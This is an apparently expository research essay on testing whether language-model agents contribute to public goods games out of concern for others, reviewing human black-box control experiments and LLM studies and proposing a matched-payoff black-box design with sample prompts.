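# Testing whether language-model agents cooperate for the sake of others in public goods games

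## What a contribution in a public goods game can and cannot show

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group divides an endowment between a private account and a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all members, whatever each put in. The group earns most when everyone contributes, yet each member earns more by keeping the money. Economists have run the game with people since at least the 1980s. More recently, researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots, play it.

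Experiments of this kind usually report how much a model contributed, but that amount alone does not show whether the model was concerned for others. An agent may contribute 20 coins because others gain, because it is following a hint in its instructions, or because it has misread the rules. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with control conditions. One is the black-box control from experiments with people, in which a player faces the payoffs of the game without knowing that a group exists.

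### The payoffs

Write *e* for the endowment, *c* for a player's own contribution and *G* for the group's total, the player's own coins included. The player earns

payoff = *e* − *c* + *m* × *G*

The marginal per-capita return, *m*, is the amount a player gets back from each coin it contributes. It equals the pool multiplier divided by the group size, *n*.

If a player contributes one more coin, its private account loses 1 and its share of the pool grows by *m*, so its payoff changes by *m* − 1, which is a loss whenever *m* is below 1. The other players' contributions affect its total payoff but not this change. A player interested only in its own earnings therefore does best to contribute nothing, whatever it expects the others to do. But the same coin returns *m* to each of the *n* players, so the group's total earnings change by *m* × *n* − 1, which is a gain whenever *m* × *n* is above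 1. The game poses a dilemma when both conditions hold.

In an example game, four players have 20 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6, so *m* = 0.4. In one round they contribute 20, 10, 5 and 0 coins. The pool holds 35, the experimenter raises it to 56, and each player receives 14.

| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Receives from the pool | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
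| C | 5 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 14 | 34 |

Together the four players earn 101 coins, against 80 if nobody had contributed and 128 if everybody had contributed everything. Player D is free riding, because it contributes nothing and takes a share of what the others contribute. If Player A had also contributed nothing, the pool would have held 15 coins and paid out 6 to each player, and A would have earned 26 instead of 14. A's contribution therefore cost A 12 coins and brought the other three players 24 in total.

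*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) also uses these parameters, which it takes from experiments with people. Self-interested players are predicted to contribute nothing. According to Teo's summary of the evidence, people start by contributing about half of their endowment, and their contributions then decline slowly over the rounds without quite reaching zero.

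### What the agent is

A language-model agent in such an experiment consists of a prompt, a history and a sampled reply. The prompt sets out the rules and asks for a decision. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a nearly minimal prompt, which says that there are three other players, that the model has $20, that its payoff is what it keeps plus half of all contributions, and that it must answer with only a whole number. In a repeated game, the program that runs the experiment adds a record of earlier rounds. The model then generates its reply by drawing each piece of text from a probability distribution. The same prompt may therefore yield 20 on one call and 0 on the next, and a contribution rate summarizes many such draws. The program reads the number and calculates the payoffs, which reach the model only as text in the next prompt.

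The model retains nothing between calls, and its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Round 3 can therefore affect round 4 only through the record in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Training can also affect how a model plays, because the game may well have appeared in its training data. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a reply in which the model identifies the situation as a classic "Public Goods Game" and then contributes $20 out of $100.

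### When a contribution is prosocial

A choice is prosocial if it lowers the agent's own payoff and the agent makes it because it benefits others. In a single round, any contribution meets the first condition when *m* is below 1. A contribution rate alone cannot show that the second is met, because it doesn't reveal why the agent contributed. An experiment can test this by removing the benefit to others while contributing still lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount. Prosocial contributions should then disappear.

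Language models can evidently make substantial contributions even when these benefit no other player. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a related game in which six players pay into a pool to avert a possible loss. In one condition the chance of a loss was zero, so paying in cost the player money and helped nobody. Four of the five models paid in anyway, on average between 18 and 37 of their 40 units. The same models might still respond to other players' gains when there are any.

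The wording of the instructions may also encourage an agent to contribute, even if it leaves the payoffs unchanged. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) contains the payoff rule, followed by a statement that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high and an instruction to consider how the agent's choice shapes later rounds. An agent that contributes after reading this may simply be responding to the implied suggestion that it should.

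Another explanation is payoff-based learning, in which the agent changes its choices in response to its own past payoffs, without regard to anyone else's. Suppose an agent in the four-player game contributes 5 coins while the others contribute 15 between them, and it earns 23. Next round it contributes 10, the others happen to contribute 45, and it earns 32. If it repeats any change that was followed by a higher payoff, it will raise its contribution again, even though the five extra coins reduced its payoff by 3 and the whole improvement came from the other players. This learning needs a history, so it cannot explain a contribution in the first round. It can also push contributions down, for example if the others happen to contribute less when the agent contributes more.

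An agent may contribute because it is confused about how contributions affect its own payoff, and its contributions alone do not distinguish this from generosity. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to justify their decisions. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, defended contributing all 20 of its tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". With *m* below 1, each of those tokens lowers the model's direct payoff. The model also mentioned that a large contribution might bring rewards from other members, which that experiment allowed. Its justification therefore contains both a probable mistake about the payoffs and a self-interested calculation. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its choice.

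That calculation is one example of cooperating strategically, in hope of a return. Where the game repeats, or where players can reward each other, a purely selfish agent may cooperate now so that others treat it well later. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tracked cooperation over ten-round games whose length the players knew. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round nine, and fell to zero in round ten, when nobody could respond. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Hope of a return cannot explain that cooperation, though Affonso acknowledges that the model may not reason backward from the end of the game.

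### How far contribution rates vary between models

If raw contributions measured a stable trait of language models, different models and designs should at least roughly agree. They do not come close.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The prompt gave the agents no goal. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 contributed by human participants in the earlier experiment that served as the template. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.39 on average. It contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while the four conventional models never contributed that little.

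This gap is hard to interpret because the agents also chose, at the start of each round, between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without that option. Llama agents picked the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and o1-mini agents 28% of the time, so the two models mostly faced different incentives. The choice of group also changed *m*, because each group shared only its own pool. This makes *m* about 0.23 in a group of all seven agents and 0.8 in a group of two. By the stated rule, an agent alone in its group would get back 1.6 tokens for each one it put in, so contributing would be in its own interest.

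*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a cleaner public goods game, with one round, four players and no sanctions. The pool doubles, so *m* = 0.5, and the model either contributes its whole endowment or keeps it. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials per model and compared conventional models with reasoning models from the same developer.

| Developer | Conventional model | Contributed (of 100) | Reasoning model | Contributed (of 100) |
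|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23 | R1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | the same, with extended thinking | 93 |

In a single-round game, a contribution cannot pay off in a later round, and the model has no earlier round to learn from. The game's wording or the model's confusion could still explain a contribution. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in explicit steps, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. They interpret this as reasoning crowding out cooperation. That may be right, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one of the trials they describe, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. At least in that trial, the procedure gave the model a goal as well as more reasoning steps.

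Both experiments used models that are now old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. Its public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5, which again gives *m* = 0.5. In the single-shot versions, all the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity, and even it kept its endowment about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

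Every game prompt in *CoopEval* tells the agent to maximise its own total points, so a model that defects is doing what the experimenters asked. This objective suits Tewolde and colleagues, who wanted to know which institutions make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, but it means the evidence doesn't establish that cooperation has vanished from recent models. Such design choices can make a large difference. At the same *m*, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's trials and in roughly 20% of the *CoopEval* games. The two designs also differ in group size, action labels, whether the model reasons first and whether it picks an action or a probability, so the objective may not be responsible for the whole drop.

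Other work suggests that a stated objective still has a strong effect on contributions. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) found, while calibrating a four-player game, that contributions were near zero when agents were instructed to maximise their final earnings. The study returned to a neutral instruction to decide how to use the available credits, because contributions near zero left hardly any room to detect a further fall.

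Models also differ from one another under neutral instructions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the standard game (four players, 20 points, *m* = 0.4, ten rounds) with a plain persona and neutral framing. First-round contributions for 11 open-weight models ranged from 15% of the endowment to 100%. The Qwen3 family spanned this whole range, with Qwen3-32B giving 15% and the smaller Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B giving everything. Bin Tareaf concludes that a result from one model is no evidence about language-model agents in general, and I think that is right.

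### Where a control has something to explain

An experimenter uses a control condition to compare how much a model contributes when others benefit with how much it contributes when nobody does. Only the difference might reflect prosocial choice. If a model contributes nothing in the ordinary game under neutral rules, the difference cannot be positive, and there is no prosocial choice to isolate. DeepSeek-R1 made 0 contributions in 100 trials, so it would be a poor subject for Li and Shirado's game with a control added.

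Contributing nothing still does not prove that an agent is indifferent to the other players. An agent might value a coin in another player's account at a fraction *w* of a coin in its own. In the four-player game with *m* = 0.4, contributing a coin costs the agent 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, so it contributes only if *w* is above one half. In Li and Shirado's game the cost is 0.5 and the others gain 1.5, which lowers the threshold to one third. An agent with *w* = 0.4 would free ride in the first game and contribute in the second. An experimenter who sees only zero contributions can therefore raise *m* or enlarge the group before concluding that the model is indifferent, as long as *m* stays below 1.

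Models that do contribute are harder to interpret. Under neutral framing, Qwen3-8B put its full endowment of 20 points into the pool in every round. We cannot tell from this whether it was responding to the other players' gains or would have put the same amount into a pool that benefits no one.

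## How the black-box control was developed in experiments with people

Economists have the same difficulty explaining why people contribute at first and then cut back. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) describes two early explanations. According to the learning hypothesis, players care mostly about their own earnings but need time to understand the game, so their early contributions reflect noise and confusion. According to the conditional cooperation hypothesis, players contribute more when others do and cut back once they meet free riders.

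These explanations are hard to separate in the ordinary game, because a player whose groupmates contribute less also earns less. In 2013 Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West introduced an asocial control, a condition that keeps the decision and its payoffs but removes or hides the other people. Their participants played a real public goods game with each other but believed they were putting coins into a "virtual black box".

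### The game inside the box

*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 236 participants. Each game lasted 20 rounds. In every round, a computer sorted the participants at random into groups of four and gave each person 40 coins. The multiplier was 1.6 in some games (*m* = 0.4) and 6.4 in others (*m* = 1.6).

The black-box instructions did not mention a group or a shared pool. Participants were told that they could keep their coins or put some into a box, which used a mathematical function to convert input coins into output coins. The function had a random component but would not change during the 20 rounds. The box might pay out more or less than a participant put in, and might pay something even if they put in nothing. After each round, participants learned only their own earnings.

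In reality the box paid out

output = *m* × own input + *m* × total input of the other three players

The first term depends only on the participant's own decision. The instructions presented the second term as chance. If the other three players put in 60 coins in total and *m* is 0.4, a participant who puts in nothing receives 24 coins and ends the round with 64. A participant who puts in 10 receives 28 and ends with 58. Each coin put in therefore costs the participant 0.6 coins, as in the open game. The payoff slope is the change in a player's own payoff for each extra coin it puts in, here −0.6.

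The researchers compared the black box with two open versions of the game. In the standard version, players knew the rules and saw what their groupmates contributed after each round. The enhanced version also showed what each groupmate earned, which a player who fully understood the rules could have worked out. Every participant played the black box and one of the open versions, in an order that varied between sessions. People who had just played the open game might guess what was in the box, so Nax and colleagues call those sessions a "grey box" and base their main analysis on the eight sessions in which the black box came first.

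When *m* was 0.4, average contributions over the rounds were very similar in the black box and the standard open game. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, report that people in both conditions began by contributing around 40 to 50% of their coins and finished at about 15%. In the final round, most people in each condition contributed nothing, while about 4% still contributed everything. Burton-Chellew and West give the final round as round 16, whereas Nax and colleagues describe games of 20 rounds. Contributions were lower in the enhanced version than in the standard one. This is some evidence against the view that people contribute in order to help, since the enhanced screen made the benefit to others easier to see.

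### A baseline of selfish players who do not know the rules

Researchers usually test for prosocial motives by comparing people with *Homo economicus*, a theoretical player that understands the game perfectly, cares only about its own money and so contributes nothing in an ordinary one-round game. Because people do contribute, many researchers have concluded that people are not purely selfish. But the contributors may instead have misunderstood the game.

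Burton-Chellew and West replaced the theoretical player with the measured behaviour of people facing the black box. These people do not know the payoff rule and have no reason to think that anyone else benefits. Their inputs therefore show how self-interested but uninformed people behave as they gain experience, and serve as the null hypothesis. If contributions in the open game are no higher than inputs to the box, a researcher cannot use the average contribution as evidence of concern for others.

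Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that the matching curves did not prove that players in the open game were learning from their payoffs. They argue only that rejecting self-interest as an explanation would require assuming that players understood the open game perfectly and that the similar contributions were a coincidence.

I think a coincidence is more plausible than this suggests, because the box hides both the other people and the payoff rule. Suppose people facing the box put in 18 coins on average. Telling them the rule might lower the average to 8, since they would now know that contributing costs them money, and telling them about the other players might raise it by 10, back to 18. The open game would then match the box, even though more than half of the contributions in it came from concern for others. Experiments in which people knowingly play with computers avoid this problem,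 because the players still know the rule.

The match in the first round is especially weak evidence. A participant who knows nothing about the box has no reason to favour any amount, and random guesses between 0 and 40 coins average 20. In an open game, an average of 20 could also come from half the players contributing everything and half nothing. The decline over later rounds is more informative, but averages can hide differences there too.

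### How individuals changed their inputs

Later studies therefore looked at how each person's decisions changed from round to round. Nax and colleagues tested whether people search differently after their payoff falls than after it holds steady or rises. The figures below combine the low-*m* and high-*m* games from the sessions in which the black box came first.

| Behaviour in the black box | After a lower payoff | After a steady or higher payoff |
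|---|---|---|
| Repeated the previous input | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
| Standard deviation of changes | 15.6 coins | 13.6 coins |
| Went back to the earlier input after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |
| Average next change, having just raised the input | −6.5 coins | −1.6 coins |
| Average next change, having just lowered the input | +5.5 coins | +2.5 coins |

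People whose payoff had fallen were more likely to change their input, made larger and more variable changes, and more often undid a change they had just made. As the last two rows show, someone who put in more and then earned less tended to cut back sharply, while someone who put in more and earned at least as much cut back only a little. A learner of this kind needs no knowledge of other players and can drift towards the choice that pays best by reversing changes that seemed to go badly.

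Nax and colleagues found broadly the same patterns in the open games, where players knew the rules, but the evidence was weaker for players who had just lowered their contribution. The payoff that followed changed their next move by only about half a coin, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in these data.

These patterns alone do not show that players in the open game ignored each other. When groupmates contribute less, a player's payoff falls, so a conditional cooperator responding to groupmates' contributions and a learner responding to payoffs may change their own contributions in the same way. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West's *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015) compared several such rules and found that adjusting contributions to raise one's own income explained individual behaviour best. Conditional cooperation disappeared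 when the game made the consequences of contributing clearer, and any social preferences that remained were more antisocial than prosocial.

The individual data showed a pattern that the average curves had hidden. According to Burton-Chellew and West's later account, players who could see their groupmates' contributions responded to them to some extent, but only if they could not also see their groupmates' earnings. They suspect that these players were copying others in the hope of learning how to play, and did not particularly want equal outcomes. The fact that the response disappeared when earnings were shown supports this, since a player who wanted to match others' contributions could still have done so. However, the display may also have discouraged fair-minded players from contributing by drawing their attention to how much the free riders were making.

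### How quickly people learn

If payoffs cause the decline, contributions should fall faster in games where players can more easily see how their own decisions affect their earnings. Groupmates' contributions can make this effect hard to see. A larger group means more contributions from others, while a higher *m* makes those contributions worth more and also reduces the cost of contributing.

Burton-Chellew and West tested this prediction in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), using a new black-box experiment and a comparison of published games. In the experiment, 216 participants each received 20 coins per round for 16 rounds. Everyone played three boxes, but the researchers analysed only each person's first box, so that experience with an earlier box could not affect the results. Average inputs fell from 46% to 15% with three players and *m*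 = 0.4, but finished at just over 50% with three players and *m* = 0.8, and with twelve players and *m* = 0.4.

The researchers also asked participants what they thought the experiment was about. The disguise evidently worked, since at most five of the 216 mentioned anything social, while 123 wrote about risk, gambling or investing.

The comparison covered 237 public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. All the games had *m* below 1. Contributions began at 49% of the endowment on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. As predicted, they fell faster in smaller groups and in games with a lower *m*.

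However, concern for others could produce the same trend, since larger groups and higher values of *m* also give an altruist more reason to keep contributing. To test this, Burton-Chellew and West fitted several models of prosocial players, some who wanted fair outcomes and others who were more patient with free riders when contributions did more good. None of these models explained the differences between games as well as the learning model did.

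Another of their results is harder to explain by prosocial motives. In the 210 games that did not display groupmates' earnings, contributions fell faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs. There was no such relationship in the 27 games that did display them. Learners who can see groupmates' earnings can look at who earned most, and free riders always earn more than the contributors in their group, so noise in the learners' own payoffs matters less. The comparison uses average contributions from studies that differed in many ways, so it cannot establish what motivated any particular player.

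### Replacing the hidden people with programs

The black box in the 2013 and 2021 experiments can be called live, because the hidden groupmates were real participants. This makes learning harder to measure, because when one participant learns to put in less, the box pays out less to the others, which changes the environment for everybody. Participants also affect each other's earnings without knowing it, which some ethics reviewers may object to. Burton-Chellew and West do not regard not telling participants this as deception, and an ethics committee that forbids deception approved the 2021 experiment.

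For their 2022 study they built a computerised black box, in which each participant's hidden groupmates were programs that put in a random whole number of coins from 0 to 20. They tested 222 new participants with the same three combinations of group size and *m* as in 2021. Some participants played the two harder combinations for 40 rounds instead of 16. The table gives the average number of coins, out of 20, that participants put in during the final round.

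| Group size and *m* | Hidden people, 16 rounds | Hidden programs, 16 rounds | Hidden programs, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, *m* = 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | not run |
| 3 players, *m* = 0.8 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 players, *m* = 0.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

The differences between hidden people and hidden programs were not statistically significant, either in the final round or in the rate of decline. Burton-Chellew and West conclude that researchers can use either version. They caution that the two curves might have separated in a longer game in the easiest setting, where people finished at 3.0 coins with hidden people and 4.7 with programs. A non-significant difference between groups of this size does not show that the two methods are equivalent. But people clearly learned in the easy setting even though their groupmates never changed their behaviour, so the learning did not depend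 on a whole group converging.

In the harder settings, people were still putting in about half of their coins after 16 rounds. An observer who saw the same flat curve in an open game might conclude that the group had established a stable norm of cooperation. But inputs in the black-box games benefited nobody, and in the longer games people were putting in much less after 40 rounds. The rate of decline did not differ significantly between the short and long games, which suggests that people had been learning slowly all along.

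Participants' beliefs moved in the same direction. After each box, the researchers asked whether there was a best number of coins to put in and, if so, what it was. The correct answer was always zero. In the three-player game with *m* = 0.8, the average answer fell from 8.9 coins after 16 rounds to 3.5 after 40. In the twelve-player game, it fell from 8.0 to 4.0.

### Separating payoff information from social information

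Another way to test the learning hypothesis is to tell players all the rules and vary only what they see after each round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, did this with 616 participants at the University of Lausanne. They played in fixed groups of four for nine rounds, with 20 units each and *m* = 0.4. Depending on their group, participants saw only their own earnings, only their groupmates' contributions, both, or neither.

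Contributions fell from 49% to 18% (3.6 percentage points per round) in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% (1.9 points per round) in groups that saw only contributions.

In the most informative comparison, contributions fell 1.5 points per round faster in groups that saw both contributions and earnings than in groups that saw only contributions. Players who understand the rules can calculate their own earnings from the contributions, so displaying those earnings gives them no new information. Adding contributions to a display of earnings made no significant difference. It is hard to see why disappointed conditional cooperators would behave like this if they fully understood the game.

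Burton-Chellew and Guérin also describe the effect of social information as negligible, but the evidence for this is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw only contributions than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points per round, which would exceed the 1.7-point gap between groups that saw only earnings and groups that saw only contributions. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that payoffs matter but leaves open how much groupmates matter.

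Before the main game, every participant made one decision with computerised groupmates, knowing that no other person would gain. Of the 616 participants, 82% contributed something. The average contribution was 41%, not far below what the same people contributed when they began playing with each other. After the main game, contributions with computerised groupmates had fallen to between 27% and 35%, depending on what the participants had seen, and fell most among those who had seen their earnings.

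When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked about motives, 54% of those who answered said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 6% said they wanted to make more than other people. But 28% said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% said they wanted to help the group even at their own expense. These are only self-reports, but they fit a mixed population better than a purely selfish one.

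Another research group found similar evidence in a different kind of experiment. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) had people interact in a competitive environment, and those with access to information about their own payoffs cooperated less in the long run.

### Games in which contributing pays the contributor

In the ordinary game, the most profitable contribution is zero, so any mistake raises the contribution and looks like generosity. When *m* is above 1, a player gets back more than they contribute, for example 1.6 coins for each coin if *m* = 1.6. Both selfish and altruistic players should then contribute everything, and a mistake can only lower the contribution.

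People sometimes fail to contribute even when contributing would benefit everybody, including themselves. Burton-Chellew and West's 2021 comparison includes ten games of this kind, in which 255 participants initially contributed 66% of their endowment on average. Neither selfishness nor a wish to help others can explain why players who understood the rules would keep a third of their coins, so some of the contributions in the ordinary game are probably mistakes as well.

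Envy or a desire to win could also explain low contributions in these games, even if players aren't confused. With *m* = 1.6, contributing a coin raises the contributor's payoff by 0.6 and every other player's by 1.6, so the contributor falls one coin further behind each of the others or loses one coin of their lead. A player who minds this more than they value the extra 0.6 will hold back. Low contributions are still evidence against altruism, because contributing raises everyone's payoff.

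Contributions rise with experience in these games, but only moderately. Burton-Chellew and West suggest two reasons why the rise isn't larger. When *m* is high, groupmates' contributions affect a player's earnings so much that the effect of the player's own contribution is hard to detect. Contributing also always produces a profit, so players who contribute too little never suffer a loss that might prompt them to reconsider.

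The 2013 experiment included black boxes with *m* = 1.6. Nax and colleagues report that average contributions differed between the information conditions much more than they did with *m* = 0.4. Some players learned to contribute everything and others did not, and progress was especially slow in the black box. The close resemblance between the black box and the open games was found at *m* = 0.4, and researchers cannot assume that it holds for other values.

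### Camerer's objection

The behavioural economist Colin Camerer objected soon after the first black-box study appeared, in a short response titled *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (2013). He accepted that the method for comparing preferences with mistakes might be useful for studying other species. But he argued that evidence from various experimental treatments, different cultures and the brain supports the view that people are prosocial and not mistaken.

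Burton-Chellew and Guérin also cite Camerer on the risk that changing a public goods game to test for confusion may turn it into a different game, in which people behave differently for unknown reasons. This is a serious concern for the black box, since someone who thinks they are gambling may take risks that they would not take with a group project. To address it, Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept the standard instructions and decision and changed only the feedback. Payoff information still sped up the decline in contributions, so that result does not depend on disguising the game.

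The response does not address all of Camerer's evidence. Burton-Chellew and West say that their 2021 comparison did not try to evaluate differences between cultures, and that people in some cultures may rely more on copying others than on their own payoffs. They also do not deny that altruistic preferences exist, and argue only that researchers have overstated their importance. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* rejects even that conclusion, arguing that confusion cannot explain the pattern of contributions.

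Part of the disagreement comes from treating the initial level of contributions and their later decline as one question. The experiments on feedback show that people contribute less as they learn how contributing affects their earnings. This learning cannot explain an initial contribution of 45%, which may combine guesses, mistakes about the rules and a real wish to help. The black box cannot separate these causes, because it withholds the rules a player would need to help anyone deliberately.

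## Building a black box with matched payoffs for language-model agents

No published study appears to have put language-model agents into a black box of this kind, where the payoffs come from a hidden group. In work on language models, "black box" usually refers to a model whose internal workings researchers cannot inspect. It can also describe a game that hides less from the agents. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) contrasts an open setting, where agents see how many opponents they have and what each one does, with a "black-box/blind" setting, where they see only aggregate market information. That information still gives them reason to think they have competitors.

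In one experiment, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives agents no payoff table. The agents see every action the other players take, but after each round each agent learns only its own payoff, with random noise added. They have to work out their incentives from experience, as people facing the black box did, but unlike those people, they know they are playing with others.

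To hide both the payoff rule and the other players, an experimenter has to write a prompt, choose the hidden co-players, return the payoffs, and check afterwards how the model interpreted the task. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are worked examples unless a source is named.

### Writing the prompt

Prompts for the open game point to other agents in many places besides the payoff rule. The prompt in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) names two fellow participants, calls the situation a public goods game, sets the goal of maximising personal payoff, and tells the model to consider the others' likely strategies. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* reveals that there are other agents by ruling out communication with them, and it requires the reply in a data field labelled "contribution". Even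 if an experimenter removed every social word from the instructions, the model could still guess from that label that its coins go to a common cause. An agent with access to files or software tools could find similar clues in folder and function names.

The instructions that Burton-Chellew and West gave to people in 2021, which divided the output into a constant part and a chance part, are a good guide to what should remain. A version for language models might read:

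> You will make 16 decisions, one in each round. You start every round with 20 coins. Choose a whole number of coins, from 0 to 20, to put into a machine. You keep the rest.
>
> The machine then pays out some coins. The payout has two parts. One part depends only on how many coins you put in this round. The other part varies between rounds, and your choice in a round cannot change it in that round. The machine follows the same rule throughout. It may pay out more or less than you put in, and it may pay out something when you put in nothing.
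>
> Your earnings for the round are the coins you kept plus the payout.
>
> Record so far: round 1, put in 8, kept 12, payout 14, earned 26.
>
> Reply with one whole number from 0 to 20.

Everything in this prompt is true whether the hidden co-players are live agents, programs or recordings. The prompt avoids the word "chance", which would be doubtful with live agents because their decisions are not a lottery. It also avoids the phrase "virtual black box", because a model's training data may include descriptions of the human experiments.

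The open game's prompt should match the black-box prompt in number of rounds, endowment, reply format and kind of record. If the open game's record also lists what each groupmate contributed, a difference between the conditions could come from that extra feedback. The prompt above sets no goal, so an experimenter who tells agents in the open game to maximise their earnings has to tell the agents facing the box to do the same.

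It is also worth checking that the model can do the arithmetic, for example by asking it in a separate call how much an agent earns if it has 20 coins, puts in 8 and receives a payout of 14. Some fairly recent models fail simple checks of this kind. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the comprehension test from an experiment with people on the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing sum or to pass. Most of the models succeeded more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded less than 23% of the time. Saponara and colleagues kept all eight, since even a model that fails the test might respond to the social preferences they assigned to it. Such models are less suitable for a black-box experiment, because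 an agent that cannot work out its own earnings will struggle to learn from them.

### Why an equal average payoff is not enough

An experimenter might try to match the box to the open game by making both pay the same on average. Suppose an agent has 20 coins, *m* is 0.4, and three other players contribute 10 coins each. If the agent contributes *c*, it earns

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (*c* + 30) = 32 − 0.6*c*

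When the agent also contributes 10 coins, the pool returns 16 to it. One possible box therefore returns 16 coins whatever the agent puts in, so an agent that puts in *x* coins earns 36 − *x*. Another multiplies the agent's own input by the group's multiplier of 1.6, so the agent earns 20 + 0.6*x*.

| Input | Open game | Box returning a fixed 16 | Box returning 1.6 times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
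| 0 | 32 | 36 | 20 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Most profitable input | 0 | 0 | 20 |

All three pay 26 coins at an input of 10. But in the box that multiplies the agent's own input, a selfish agent should put in everything, so high inputs there wouldn't help explain why agents contribute in the open game. The fixed box has the same best input as the open game, but its slope is steeper. Each coin put in costs the agent a full coin instead of 0.6, so the agent can learn to stop sooner than it could in the open game.

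A box that returns 12 + 0.4*x* gives exactly the same payoffs as the open game, as long as the other players never change what they contribute. In a real game they do change, which adds noise to the agent's earnings. If each of three co-players picks a random whole number from 0 to 20, the payout has a standard deviation of about 4.2 coins. An agent that raises its input by 10 coins then loses 6 on average, but about 15% of the time it earns more than in the previous round. If it raises its input by one coin, it earns more about 46% of the time. In a box without noise, an agent can work out the slope from two different inputs.

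How payoffs change over the rounds also matters. Suppose the three co-players in the open game contribute a total of 45 coins in the first round and 15 in the last. An agent that never changes its own contribution would earn 12 coins less in the last round than in the first. The experiments with people showed that players tend to experiment more when their earnings have just fallen. A black box whose average payout stays flat for 16 rounds would not prompt that reaction, even if its slope and noise matched those of the open game.

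### Choosing the hidden co-players

All three kinds of hidden co-player give the correct slope within a round if the program calculates each payout as *m* times the total of all inputs, but they differ in everything else.

| Hidden co-players | Noise | Path over the rounds | Do they react to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live agents, each facing its own box | Depends on how much these agents vary their inputs | Follows the box agents' own learning | Yes, through their payoffs |
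| Programs that pick random numbers | Set by the experimenter | Flat, unless the experimenter programs a trend | No |
| Contributions recorded from the open game | Same as in the open game | Same as in the open game | No |

In a live black box for models, the program sends the prompt to several agents at once, adds up their numbers, and returns each agent's payout. This is closest to the original human design, but it has a problem that is much more serious for models than for people. The agents may all be copies of one model, so they are likely to make similar choices at similar times. If four copies always choose the same number *x* and *m* is 0.4, each of them earns

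20 − *x* + 0.4 × 4*x* = 20 + 0.6*x*

These are the payoffs of the misleading box that returns 1.6 times the input. If the other copies' inputs are held fixed, a copy still earns the most by putting in 0. But the copies never see that case, and in their records the rounds with high inputs were also the rounds with high earnings, so an agent that learns from its payoffs could learn to put in everything.

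The copies need not match perfectly for this to happen. If inputs vary equally and the correlation between any two agents' inputs is *r*, the slope that an agent would estimate from its own record is

−(1 − *m*) + *m* × (*n* − 1) × *r*

With four agents and *m* = 0.4, this is −0.6 + 1.2*r*, which is positive when *r* is above 0.5. A shared downward trend is enough to produce such a correlation. The open game can have the same problem if copies of one model play together, though the correlation may be stronger or weaker. An experimenter who uses live agents should therefore measure the correlation in both conditions, and could reduce it by mixing different models.

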